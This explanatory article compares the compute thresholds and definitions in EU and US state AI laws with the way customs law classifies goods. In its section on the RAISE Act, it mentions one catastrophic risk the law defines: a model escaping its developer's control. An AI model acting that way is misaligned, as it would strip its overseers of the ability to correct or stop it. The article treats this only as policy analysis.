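# Threshold definitions in AI regulation: which systems, models and companies a rule covers

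## What a threshold does, and the AI thresholds now in law

Since 2023, governments have mostly decided which models their advanced AI laws cover by how much computation a developer used to train the model. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, is above the threshold in Europe but below the one in California. Estimates put its training at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) or more, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, and no model known at the time of writing had passed 10^26. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Unless the provider shows otherwise, a model above that threshold is classified as having systemic risk, the Act's term for the risks of the most capable or most influential general-purpose models, and the provider takes on extra duties. California,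 New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26, so Llama 3.1 405B is not a "frontier model" under their laws and the duties attached to that label don't apply.

The American compute threshold is ten times the European one. According to the article, the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a company that keeps scaling up could come under the European rule well over a year before the American ones.

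### Threshold and coverage

A threshold is a rule that compares a quantity with a value and attaches duties to whatever exceeds it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines thresholds similarly and gives examples from outside AI. For instance, the Federal Reserve applies closer scrutiny to US banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Most risks vary continuously, as the report points out, but a threshold changes a company's duties abruptly at a single value. The benefit is that a company can find out whether the rule applies to it.

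Coverage is the set of products, models and companies to which a rule applies. A rule can cover things that its purpose does not require (over-inclusion) or miss things that it should cover (under-inclusion). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expect any threshold based on compute to do some of both, because some models that took enormous amounts of computation will be of little concern, while some small ones could do serious harm.

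MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, shows why small models matter. Its users once set it to search for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including some known biochemical agents. *The role of compute thresholds* cites the case as a risk from specialised models, and adds that AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a leading language model. A general threshold low enough to cover tools like these would presumably also cover many ordinary models. A legislature that relies on a single number therefore has to trade off missing dangerous models against covering ordinary ones.

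### An amount of computation, not a speed

The unit in these laws is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. The AI Act's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The American texts also count integer operations, so a developer who trained a model in whole-number arithmetic would still have to count those steps in New York. Article 51 of the AI Act, however, refers only to floating-point operations. Almost all training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler say this could change.

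Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model. During training, a computer runs a large body of data through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over and over. Every adjustment costs arithmetic, so the total grows with the number of parameters and with the amount of data. (Regulators and researchers disagree about whether later rounds of training belong in the total.)

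People often confuse this total with the speed of the hardware, which engineers measure in operations per second and abbreviate similarly, as FLOP/s. *The role of compute thresholds* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler use Nvidia's A100 chip as an example, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 of them would pass 10^25 in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. It would take longer in practice because chips seldom run at top speed throughout training. Faster chips would shorten the time without changing the total for the same model.

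A rule can set its threshold on training compute or on computing capacity per second. US Executive Order 14110, the first legal instrument with a training-compute threshold, also separately required reporting for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second. The owner of a large enough cluster could have to report it without ever having trained a model.

### The European presumption

The EU's threshold works through a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws automatically but the affected company may try to disprove. Under the basic test in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of the provision, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with technical tools such as benchmarks. Under the second paragraph, the law presumes a model has those capabilities if its training took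 more than 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to test for them first.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may contest the classification by showing that, given its capabilities, the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

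The threshold therefore mostly determines who has to make the case. To correct over-inclusion, a provider can argue that its model should be excluded even though it is above 10^25 operations, and to correct under-inclusion, the Commission can argue that a model below that number should be included. Both routes require someone to show what a model can do, which is much harder than counting operations.

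A provider that stays in the class must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. An EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026 amended the AI Act to give companies more time to meet its rules for high-risk systems, but Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Act's consolidated text of that date still contains the 10^25 figure.

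### How 10^26 came into American law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about current or planned training, describe how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", because such models need far less compute and could still help somebody make a biological weapon. The order treated the general threshold as interim and authorised the Secretary of Commerce to update it.

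Under the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers, and another in September 2024 on regular reports from developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, and a further order directed a review of the actions taken under the revoked one.

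California had meanwhile tried to put the same number into a statute. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its amended form, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computation cost more than $100 million at the start of training. As computing gets cheaper, smaller developers can reach a fixed number of operations, and the cost test would have exempted them. It would also have exempted a dangerous model trained for less than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) would have produced a new covered model if it took more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and a derivative of the old one if it took less. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

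He then commissioned the study by Bommasani and colleagues, which was published in June 2025 and advised against using training compute alone. California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 figure, drops the cost condition, and adds a revenue test that limits the heavier duties to large companies.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally set a threshold of both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier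 AI Developers* (2026) reports, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act into line with California's law.

The final wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold.

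Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act repeats New York's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the thresholds of all three states as materially identical. Illinois adds a requirement that large developers arrange an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028.

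None of the three states adopted the order's lower threshold for biology. A model trained on gene sequences with 10^24 operations would have been reportable in 2024, but none of the three Acts covers it.

| Law | Training-compute trigger | What crossing it brings | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | In force | European Commission |
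| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost | Regulation as a "covered model" | Vetoed September 2024 | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |
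| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | Latham & Watkins |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; audits of large developers from 2028 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |

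Given those dates, only the European and Californian triggers in the table bind anyone in December 2026. Elsewhere, South Korea has an AI Basic Act with an enforcement decree, and Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that included training compute in its criteria for "critical AI".

Whether the state laws last depends partly on the federal government. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so the Acts stand unless a court or Congress displaces them. In June 2026 President Trump signed another order, which set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, so it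 imposes no duty on anyone who crosses a threshold.

New York and Illinois have both prepared for a federal rule. Each lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal duty that the state agency has designated. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said the three states were starting to create "a de facto national framework", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

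### A first filter

Most of the rules in the table use a compute threshold to pick out models that somebody should examine, not to mark the point where a model becomes hazardous. The RAISE Act defines the danger separately, as a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers above 10^26 operations must publish a framework with their own thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, so a simple compute count determines who must do the more demanding assessment of capabilities.

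That order is practical because a developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the dataset's size before training begins, whereas capability tests need a trained model, cost more, and have no standard method. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is currently the most suitable metric for an "initial filter", which should trigger notification and further study but should generally not determine what safeguards a model finally needs. Bommasani and colleagues think results from risk evaluations and evidence of impact on the public are more promising, though not yet practical. They say only that compute thresholds, "if [they] are used at all", may work best as a cheap first screen.

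A filter burdens those it catches by mistake. The EU's cybersecurity duty, for instance, is a protective measure and not just an inquiry. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions on the basis of compute, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary, and the European right of rebuttal is one way to do that. The state definitions have no equivalent. In New York, a foundation model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model however harmless it turns out to be. This matters little for a smaller developer while the model causes no incidents, since the routine transparency report covers such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A yearly outside audit is a heavier obligation to impose on the basis of compute alone.

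Under the state definitions, too, a foundation model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The Illinois Act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

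## How trade law decides what counts as a manufacture

Customs officials and importers argued over definitions long before anyone regulated AI. The wording of a law can determine whether a company owes tax on a product, needs a permit for it or owes nothing, and the word "manufacture" has repeatedly caused disputes. In the 1880s, an importer in Philadelphia owed a 35% duty on decorative seashells if they were "manufactures of shells", and nothing if they were shells "not manufactured".

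Most customs disputes now begin with the Harmonized System, the international list of numbered headings that customs authorities use to classify goods. A heading has four digits, and further digits mark its subheadings. Each country sets its own duty rates for the resulting lines, so the choice of line can change the duty owed tenfold.

### From a product to a heading

A customs official works through six rules in numerical order. The World Customs Organization's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system* explains them with examples. Under Rule 1, the words of the headings decide, together with the legal notes to each section and chapter. Chapter titles have no legal force. Rule 1 is enough for many goods. A live horse, for example, belongs under heading 01.01 because that heading covers live horses. Rule 1 also settles most American disputes, according to Judge Richard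 Eaton (2023) in *ME Global, Inc. v. United States*, a case about steel rods.

Rule 2 deals with goods that are unfinished, in pieces or mixed. A bicycle without its saddle and tyres is still classified as a bicycle because it has the "essential character" of one. A bicycle that arrives as a box of parts is also classified as a bicycle, however complicated the assembly, provided the parts need no further working. The rule also covers blanks, such as the small threaded plastic tubes that a factory later expands into bottles. A blank must have the approximate shape of the finished article and, except in unusual cases, be usable only for making that article, so a plain metal bar doesn't qualify. A heading that names a substance also covers mixtures containing it, unless the addition changes the goods so much that the description no longer fits.

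This often leaves a product under two headings, and officials use Rule 3 to choose between them. They first look for the more specific description, so a tufted carpet made for cars goes under carpets, not car accessories. If neither description is more specific, they look for the material or component that gives the whole its essential character, so a boxed spaghetti meal with cheese and tomato sauce counts as pasta. Essential character may depend on weight, bulk, value or the part a component plays in the product's use, and the explanatory notes acknowledge that the deciding factor varies from one kind of goods to another. A bottle of wine packed with a bottle of spirits does not qualify as a set, so officials classify each bottle separately.

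When essential character doesn't settle the question, the candidate heading that comes last in numerical order applies. This rule has little merit beyond always producing a result. Under Rule 4, goods that fit no heading go under the heading for the goods they most resemble. Rule 5 covers containers (a camera case is classified with its camera, but a silver caddy is not classified with its tea), and Rule 6 applies the same rules to the choice among subheadings.

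Officials have to decide whether a good is a manufacture when a legislature uses that word in a tariff, a refund scheme or a permit rule. Nothing in the six rules requires them to decide this.

### Still a shell, still a cork, still a chicken

J. H. Wiegmann & Son had bought the Philadelphia shells in London, where dealers cleaned them with acid and ground some on an emery wheel to expose the pearly layer inside. Others were etched with the Lord's Prayer. The collector of customs charged a 35% duty on the ground and etched shells, and the firm sued him. In *Hartranft v. Wiegmann* (1887), Justice Blatchford recounted how the Treasury had changed its position. The Treasury ruled in 1872 that cleaning and polishing shells with acid did not make them manufactures, in 1876 that engraving them did, and in 1877 that ground shells were exempt because they were still recognizable as shells. But it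 later taxed cleaned and ground shells.

The Supreme Court sided with the importer because nobody had turned the shells into "a new and different article, having a distinctive name, character or use". Labour alone was not enough, since scoured wool is not a manufacture of wool. An earlier court had likewise ruled that copper plates with raised edges, ready for a coppersmith to make into vessels, were not manufactures, because people still bought them by the pound as copper. Rubber shoes from Brazil did count as a manufacture because, although their makers had only let sap harden on a mould, the result was a shoe. Blatchford added that the importer would have had the benefit of any doubt.

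Anheuser-Busch later wanted the opposite answer. It had paid duty on corks from Spain, and Congress let companies reclaim 99% of the duty on imported materials if they used them to manufacture goods in the United States and then exported those goods. About $27,000 was at stake. Over as long as three days, the brewery washed and steamed the corks, dried them with blasts of air and dipped them in glycerin and alcohol in secret proportions, so that the beer wouldn't taste of cork. In *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States* (1908), Justice McKenna applied the shell test and concluded that a treated cork "is still a cork". He also saw merit in the government's argument that the company had exported beer, not corks.

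The brewer had a better case than the shell importer's opponents. The test is name, character *or* use, so a new use could be enough, and the lower court had found that beer could not safely be exported without carefully treated corks. The treatment created a new use if that use is described as "sealing export beer", but not if it is described as "stopping a bottle". The test doesn't specify how broadly to describe the use, and here that choice largely determines the answer.

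In 1956 the same test determined which trucking companies needed a federal certificate. Carriers working across state lines had to get one from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the transport regulator. To keep haulage cheap for farmers, Congress had exempted trucks carrying agricultural commodities, "not including manufactured products thereof". Three rivals complained that Frozen Food Express was carrying meat and dressed poultry (killed, plucked and gutted birds) without a certificate, and the Commission ordered it to stop.

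In *East Texas Motor Freight Lines v. Frozen Food Express* (1956), Justice Douglas held that dressed poultry was exempt. The House had replaced "unprocessed" in the bill so that pasteurised milk and ginned cotton would qualify, and Douglas thought a dressed chicken was no more altered than those. He reasoned that a commodity that keeps a "continuing substantial identity" through processing is not a manufacture, but admitted that processing and manufacturing merge at some point.

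The Commission's power to regulate the trucker depended on what a slaughterhouse had done to the chicken, even though the trucker had no part in processing it. Douglas explained in a footnote that the exemption concerned the stage of processing and not the person who did it, so the definition of a product determined which companies the law covered.

The trial court had agreed with the Commission that fresh and frozen meat was outside the exemption, and nobody appealed that part, so a carrier needed a certificate to haul a side of beef but not a plucked chicken. Four justices dissented because they thought the Commission could reasonably treat meat and poultry alike, and they would have deferred to its practice of more than fifteen years.

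The decision didn't end the arguments either. The Commission had spent two years compiling a 71-page list of exempt and non-exempt commodities, according to a *Michigan Law Review* note, *Administrative Law*. In a companion case, the Supreme Court allowed a trucker to challenge the list. The products still in dispute in *Frozen Food Express v. United States* (1956), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, included chopped hay and redried tobacco leaves. Fifteen years later, the plaintiffs in *Gold Kist, Inc. v. United States* invoked the chicken test for cooked poultry.

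### Refined copper

Official statistics have the same problem, even without litigation. A copper refinery dissolves impure copper in an acid bath and uses an electric current to deposit plates of nearly pure copper. Whether those plates count as manufactured goods depends on which United Nations classification a statistician uses.

The Standard International Trade Classification (SITC) sorts traded goods. The World Bank, among others, counts its sections 5 to 8 (chemicals, goods classed by material, machinery and miscellaneous articles) as manufactures, except for division 68, non-ferrous metals. Refined copper is in division 68, so it is not counted as a manufactured export. But the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC), which sorts economic activities, classes copper refining as manufacturing.

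Suppose a country exports $8 billion of refined copper and $2 billion of clothing. Under the usual trade definition, which excludes refined copper, manufactures make up 20% of its exports. If everything its manufacturing industry produced is counted, the share is 100%. The trade definition is useful for measuring how far a country depends on commodity prices, and the industrial definition for studying what its factories and their workers do. A tax break for "exporters of manufactures" would need to specify which definition it used, to avoid a legal dispute over whether the copper refinery qualified.

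The trade definition also seems cruder than its purpose requires. Division 68 contains copper wire and tube as well as refined metal, so the manufactures total excludes bare copper wire drawn in a factory as well as metal from a refinery.

### Steel rods in 2023

How much a product has been processed can still decide whether its importer owes a large tariff bill. ME Global imported Chinese steel rods that mining companies use to crush ore inside a rotating drum. Its joint venture in China had cut hot-rolled bars to length, heated and forged them, then quenched them in water to give them a hard surface and a softer core that would not snap. ME Global owed the 25% national-security tariff that President Trump imposed on steel in 2018 if the rods were still "bars and rods", but not if they had become "grinding balls and similar articles for mills".

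ME Global argued, much as Anheuser-Busch had, that processing for a special purpose had produced a new article. Eaton rejected this by applying the Harmonized System's rules in order. Headings come before subheadings, so he first compared only "other bars and rods of other alloy steel" with "other articles of iron or steel", and set aside the words about grinding balls, which were in a subheading. Neither heading describes goods by their use, so it did not matter that the rods were suitable only for crushing ore. "Other articles" is also a catch-all, which applies only when no more specific heading fits.

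The remaining question was whether the rods met the definition of alloy steel, for which a legal note required 0.3% chromium or more. The company's own tests had found between 0.3% and 0.39%, so even the lowest reading met the threshold. The rods were therefore classified as "bars and rods", and ME Global owed the 25% duty.

The method is more predictable than asking whether a cork is still a cork, but it can leave out the fact that matters most commercially. Quenching made these rods useful in a mill, yet both sides agreed that it did not count under the chapter's definition of "further worked", which lists treatments such as polishing, painting and coating with metal.

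### Arguing over a category, and designing for it

Toy Biz, a subsidiary of Marvel, imported action figures of the X-Men and other characters from China in 1993 and 1994. Judge Ridgway put the number at about 90 in an early opinion in the resulting case. The tariff was 12% on dolls, which had to represent human beings, and 6.8% on toys representing animals or "non-human creatures". Toy Biz went to court to prove that the X-Men were not human, so that the lower rate would apply.

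Toy Biz won in 2003, after what Kidscreen's *Quick Hits* (2003) called a six-year court battle, and became entitled to compensation. The deciding opinion, by Judge Judith Barzilay, was the court's fourth in the case. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003) notes that dolls and toys had both become duty-free by then, so the dispute mattered only for past shipments. Customs had classified some Power Rangers figures as toys because the characters were not human in the story, so physically similar figures could be subject to different duties because of the plot.

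While Toy Biz argued about a product that already existed, Ford designed one with the tariff in mind. The United States charges 2.5% on imported passenger cars and 25% on cargo vans, a rate that dates from a 1960s dispute with Europe over chicken. Ford shipped its Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a rear row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. After they cleared customs, it removed the rear seats from many of the vans and sold those as cargo vans.

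American law permits some of this. Customs officials generally classify a good as it arrives, and a company may design a product to fall under a heading with a lower duty, a practice called "tariff engineering", as long as it does not disguise what the product is. The trade court accepted Ford's argument in 2017. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court above it, reversed in 2019 because the heading covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". Eaton explains that most headings name a thing, and a court should not read a use into them, but the words "principally designed for" made intended use relevant. Seats that Ford planned to remove were therefore weak evidence of a passenger vehicle. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims, without a finding of liability.

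The outcomes for the van and the rods are consistent, even though intended use counted against Ford and could not help ME Global. In both cases, the wording of the tariff heading determined whether intended use mattered. A drafter who wants a definition to cover products designed to avoid it can write intended use into the definition, but officials then have to find out what a company intended.

### Rulings, protests and the trade court

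Importers can ask US Customs and Border Protection for an advance ruling on goods that have not yet been shipped. The ruling binds the agency until the agency modifies or revokes it. The agency publishes its rulings so that other importers can see its reasoning. In one ruling letter, *The tariff classification of a Buzz Lightyear toy figure with DVD case*, Customs decided that the toy and the case were not a set because they did not complement each other or serve a common activity. It therefore classified them separately, and the figure was duty-free.

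Without a ruling, disputes usually start after the goods arrive. Smiszek (2024) describes the steps in *Jurisdiction and History of Tariff Classification Litigation in the U.S.* Customs may request more information and then send a notice that it proposes to change the entry or has already changed it. It then "liquidates" the entry, which fixes the final duty. An importer who disagrees can file a protest with Customs and, if Customs denies it, sue in the Court of International Trade. Most importers accept the loss rather than sue, unless a lot of money is at stake or the decision would affect future shipments.

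The court reviews the government's classification afresh. According to Judge Timothy Stanceu in *HyAxiom, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the importer must show that the classification is wrong, and the court presumes that Customs has its facts right but not that it has read the law correctly. If the importer succeeds, the court must find the correct classification itself. It may consult dictionaries and scientific authorities, as well as the World Customs Organization's explanatory notes, which are persuasive but not binding.

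Classification disputes can take years to resolve. HyAxiom imported two components of a hydrogen fuel-cell generator in November 2018. They entered free of duty as gas generators, but in January 2020 Customs reclassified them as generator parts, which carry a 3% duty. The company protested in April, lost in August and sued the following February. In August 2024, nearly six years after the goods arrived, Stanceu declined to rule for either side because the parties still disagreed about the components' principal function, which is a question of fact.

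For much of the nineteenth century, Smiszek writes, an importer who disputed a duty had to sue the customs collector personally, and collectors often kept the money in case they lost. Customs suits became so numerous that in 1890 Congress set up a specialist board, from which the present court descends.

### What carries over to AI rules

The most basic lesson, which applies directly to AI rules, is that a definition works for the purpose it was written for. New York and California can share a definition of "frontier model" because their laws do much the same thing. A legislature that borrowed it for a tax or a liability rule could get a result as odd as the copper refinery's.

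Fine-tuned models, like the corks, raise the question of how much work turns one thing into a different thing. "Name, character or use" would be a poor test here, since a company can easily rename a model, and a general-purpose model already has thousands of uses. A numerical threshold, like the 0.3% for chromium, is easier to apply. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate one for fine-tuning.

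But a laboratory can test a steel rod for chromium. Eaton repeats a saying of the customs courts that the merchandise is "often a potent witness", and where he had no sample he could at least study photographs and company specifications. The weights of a trained model are no such witness to training compute, because they contain no count of the operations that produced them. Regulators have to rely on the developer's records or on outside estimates. (The Harmonized System does apply to AI chips, which are physical goods.)

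A shipment also reaches the border at a particular moment and in a particular condition, but a model has no equivalent point at which to classify it. Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer's status depends on how far it *intends* to take a training run, much as the status of Ford's vans depended on what Ford planned to do with the seats. Developers could try something like tariff engineering by stopping just short of the threshold, though if they really stop, the rule has at least limited the compute. A closer equivalent of the removable seats would be a developer that stops, releases the model and has another company continue the training.

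Customs law also has a heading for every product. A product that doesn't fit one heading goes under another, if necessary a catch-all or the heading for the goods it most resembles, and a mistake usually means the wrong rate of duty. The American state laws have a single category, so a model that falls outside it has no other category to go in. No specialist court with a century of decisions on similar goods will hear appeals against AI classifications, so early rulings will probably have to rely on the statute's wording and on analogies from other fields.

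Errors also have different consequences in AI regulation. Toy Biz overpaid in the mid-1990s and could get its money back. An AI developer whose model was wrongly covered would want roughly the same, although it could not recover its engineers' time. But if the regulator wrongly leaves out a dangerous model, a later correction cannot undo harm the model has already caused. That is a reason to be wary of Blatchford's rule that doubt favours the importer. The rule makes sense for a tax on shells, but in a safety law it would leave every unclear case uncovered.

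## Defining the AI system, model or tool that a rule covers

A compute threshold applies only to things that already meet the law's basic definitions. For example, the EU presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but only for general-purpose AI models. The presumption would not apply to a model that only plays chess, even if its developer used 10^26 FLOP to train it.

The AI Act regulates both models and systems. A model is a set of trained parameters together with the design that uses them. A system is the working software, which may combine one or more models with an interface, a database and ordinary code. For instance, a recruitment tool is a system, and the language model inside it may come from another company. The extra duties on models depend mainly on compute and capability, while most duties on systems depend on the provider's intended use. New York City and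 California also define automated decision tools by their use, but add a condition about how much the tool influences the person making the decision.

### What counts as an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act into seven elements. An AI system (1) is machine-based, (2) is designed to operate with some autonomy and (3) may adapt after deployment. It (4) has explicit or implicit objectives and (5) infers from its input how to generate (6) outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that (7) can influence a physical or virtual environment.

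Most of these elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers any computer, including quantum and biological ones. The autonomy condition excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand, so software that takes typed input and works out a result by itself has enough autonomy. Adaptation after deployment is optional, because the definition uses the word "may". A system's objectives can be implicit in its training data. Almost any useful program produces output that influences an environment, even if only a digital one.

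So only inference separates AI from other software. The Commission applies the word both to how developers build a system and to how it runs. It accepts two kinds of techniques, machine learning (as in a spam filter that learns from labelled emails) and reasoning from knowledge that experts have written down (as in early programs for medical diagnosis). A decades-old system that learns nothing from data can therefore count as AI. But one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory statements before its articles) excludes software that only carries out operations automatically under rules that people wrote.

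The Commission describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions. Examples are a database search for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales by region without recommending what to promote.
- **Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position by a preset formula.
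- **Simple prediction** includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's, or a shop's daily sales from their past average.
- **Aids to mathematical optimisation** may use machine learning to speed up an established calculation. One such program approximates the behaviour of clouds inside a physics-based weather forecast, and another allocates bandwidth on a satellite.

Some of these boundaries are hard to defend. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques based on logic and knowledge, yet it excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It also excludes simple prediction programs because their performance is so basic, while conceding that they may technically use machine learning. A provider would therefore have to compare its software's performance with that of a basic statistical rule to find out whether the Act applies.

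A bank could cite the Commission's guidelines to argue either that its credit-scoring software is an AI system or that it is not. Banks have long used logistic regression, a statistical method that can estimate the chance of default from past loans. The Commission names logistic regression among the established methods in its optimisation exclusion, and treats many years of use as a sign that software does only basic data processing. But the same guidelines treat learning from labelled examples as a standard case of AI, and evaluating people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

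Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* criticises the guidelines for not giving businesses the legal certainty they had hoped for. The Commission never promised a mechanical test, and it says that each system needs its own assessment, that no exhaustive list is possible and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The broad definition burdens companies less than it might, because the Act imposes no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. A company whose software meets the definition usually has duties only if a second definition also applies.

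### General-purpose models and the 10^23 test

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

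The definition contains no number, and a provider could dispute what "significant" and "wide" mean. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (including speech and computer code) or images or video from text.

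The number comes indirectly from a recital in the Act, which states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should be considered general. The Commission converted this into compute, which reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data in a single figure. It added the condition on outputs because a model that handles language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually do less, but the Commission thought them flexible enough to include.

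Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) recounts that the consultation paper had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, since universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the final version relies on eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and training compute between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so at least one of them is below the threshold. The threshold is a rounded value for a typical model of about a billion parameters and doesn't mark any particular change in a model's abilities.

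A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that is in fact general counts even if it misses the criterion. Most of the Commission's examples are models trained using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| Example in the guidelines | Training compute | Meets the indicative criterion? | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
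| Model trained on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
| Text model that cannot perform a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No, too little compute | No |
| Model for transcribing speech, or for reading text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only that |
| Model for sharpening images, or for filling in damaged parts of them | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it does only that |
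| Model for generating music with lyrics, or sound effects | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it does only that |
| Model for playing chess or video games, or for modelling the weather | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong kind of output | No |

The chess and weather models don't meet the output requirement, so nobody needs to examine how general they are. The transcription model meets both the compute and output requirements and is excluded only because it can do a single task. The output requirement refers to generating images from text, but the image sharpener starts from another image, so on a literal reading it should fail. The Commission treats it as passing and then excludes it for being narrow. The result is the same, but a provider with a more versatile image editor would want to know which step applies.

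The examples also leave out the hardest borderline cases, since hardly anyone would call a transcription model general-purpose. A model trained only to write code is harder to classify. Code counts as text, so the model meets the criterion if it is trained with enough compute, but programming could be considered one narrow task or many distinct ones.

The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the compute and output conditions as if they alone decided whether a model is covered. It doesn't mention the exceptions, so a provider who read only this announcement could misjudge whether its model is covered. The announcement does say that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will follow them in enforcement. Failing the criterion is therefore good evidence that a provider has no duties, but a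 court could disagree.

Providers of general-purpose models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. The duties are much heavier for models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Wrongly covering a small model at the 10^23 FLOP threshold therefore does less damage than making the same mistake at 10^25.

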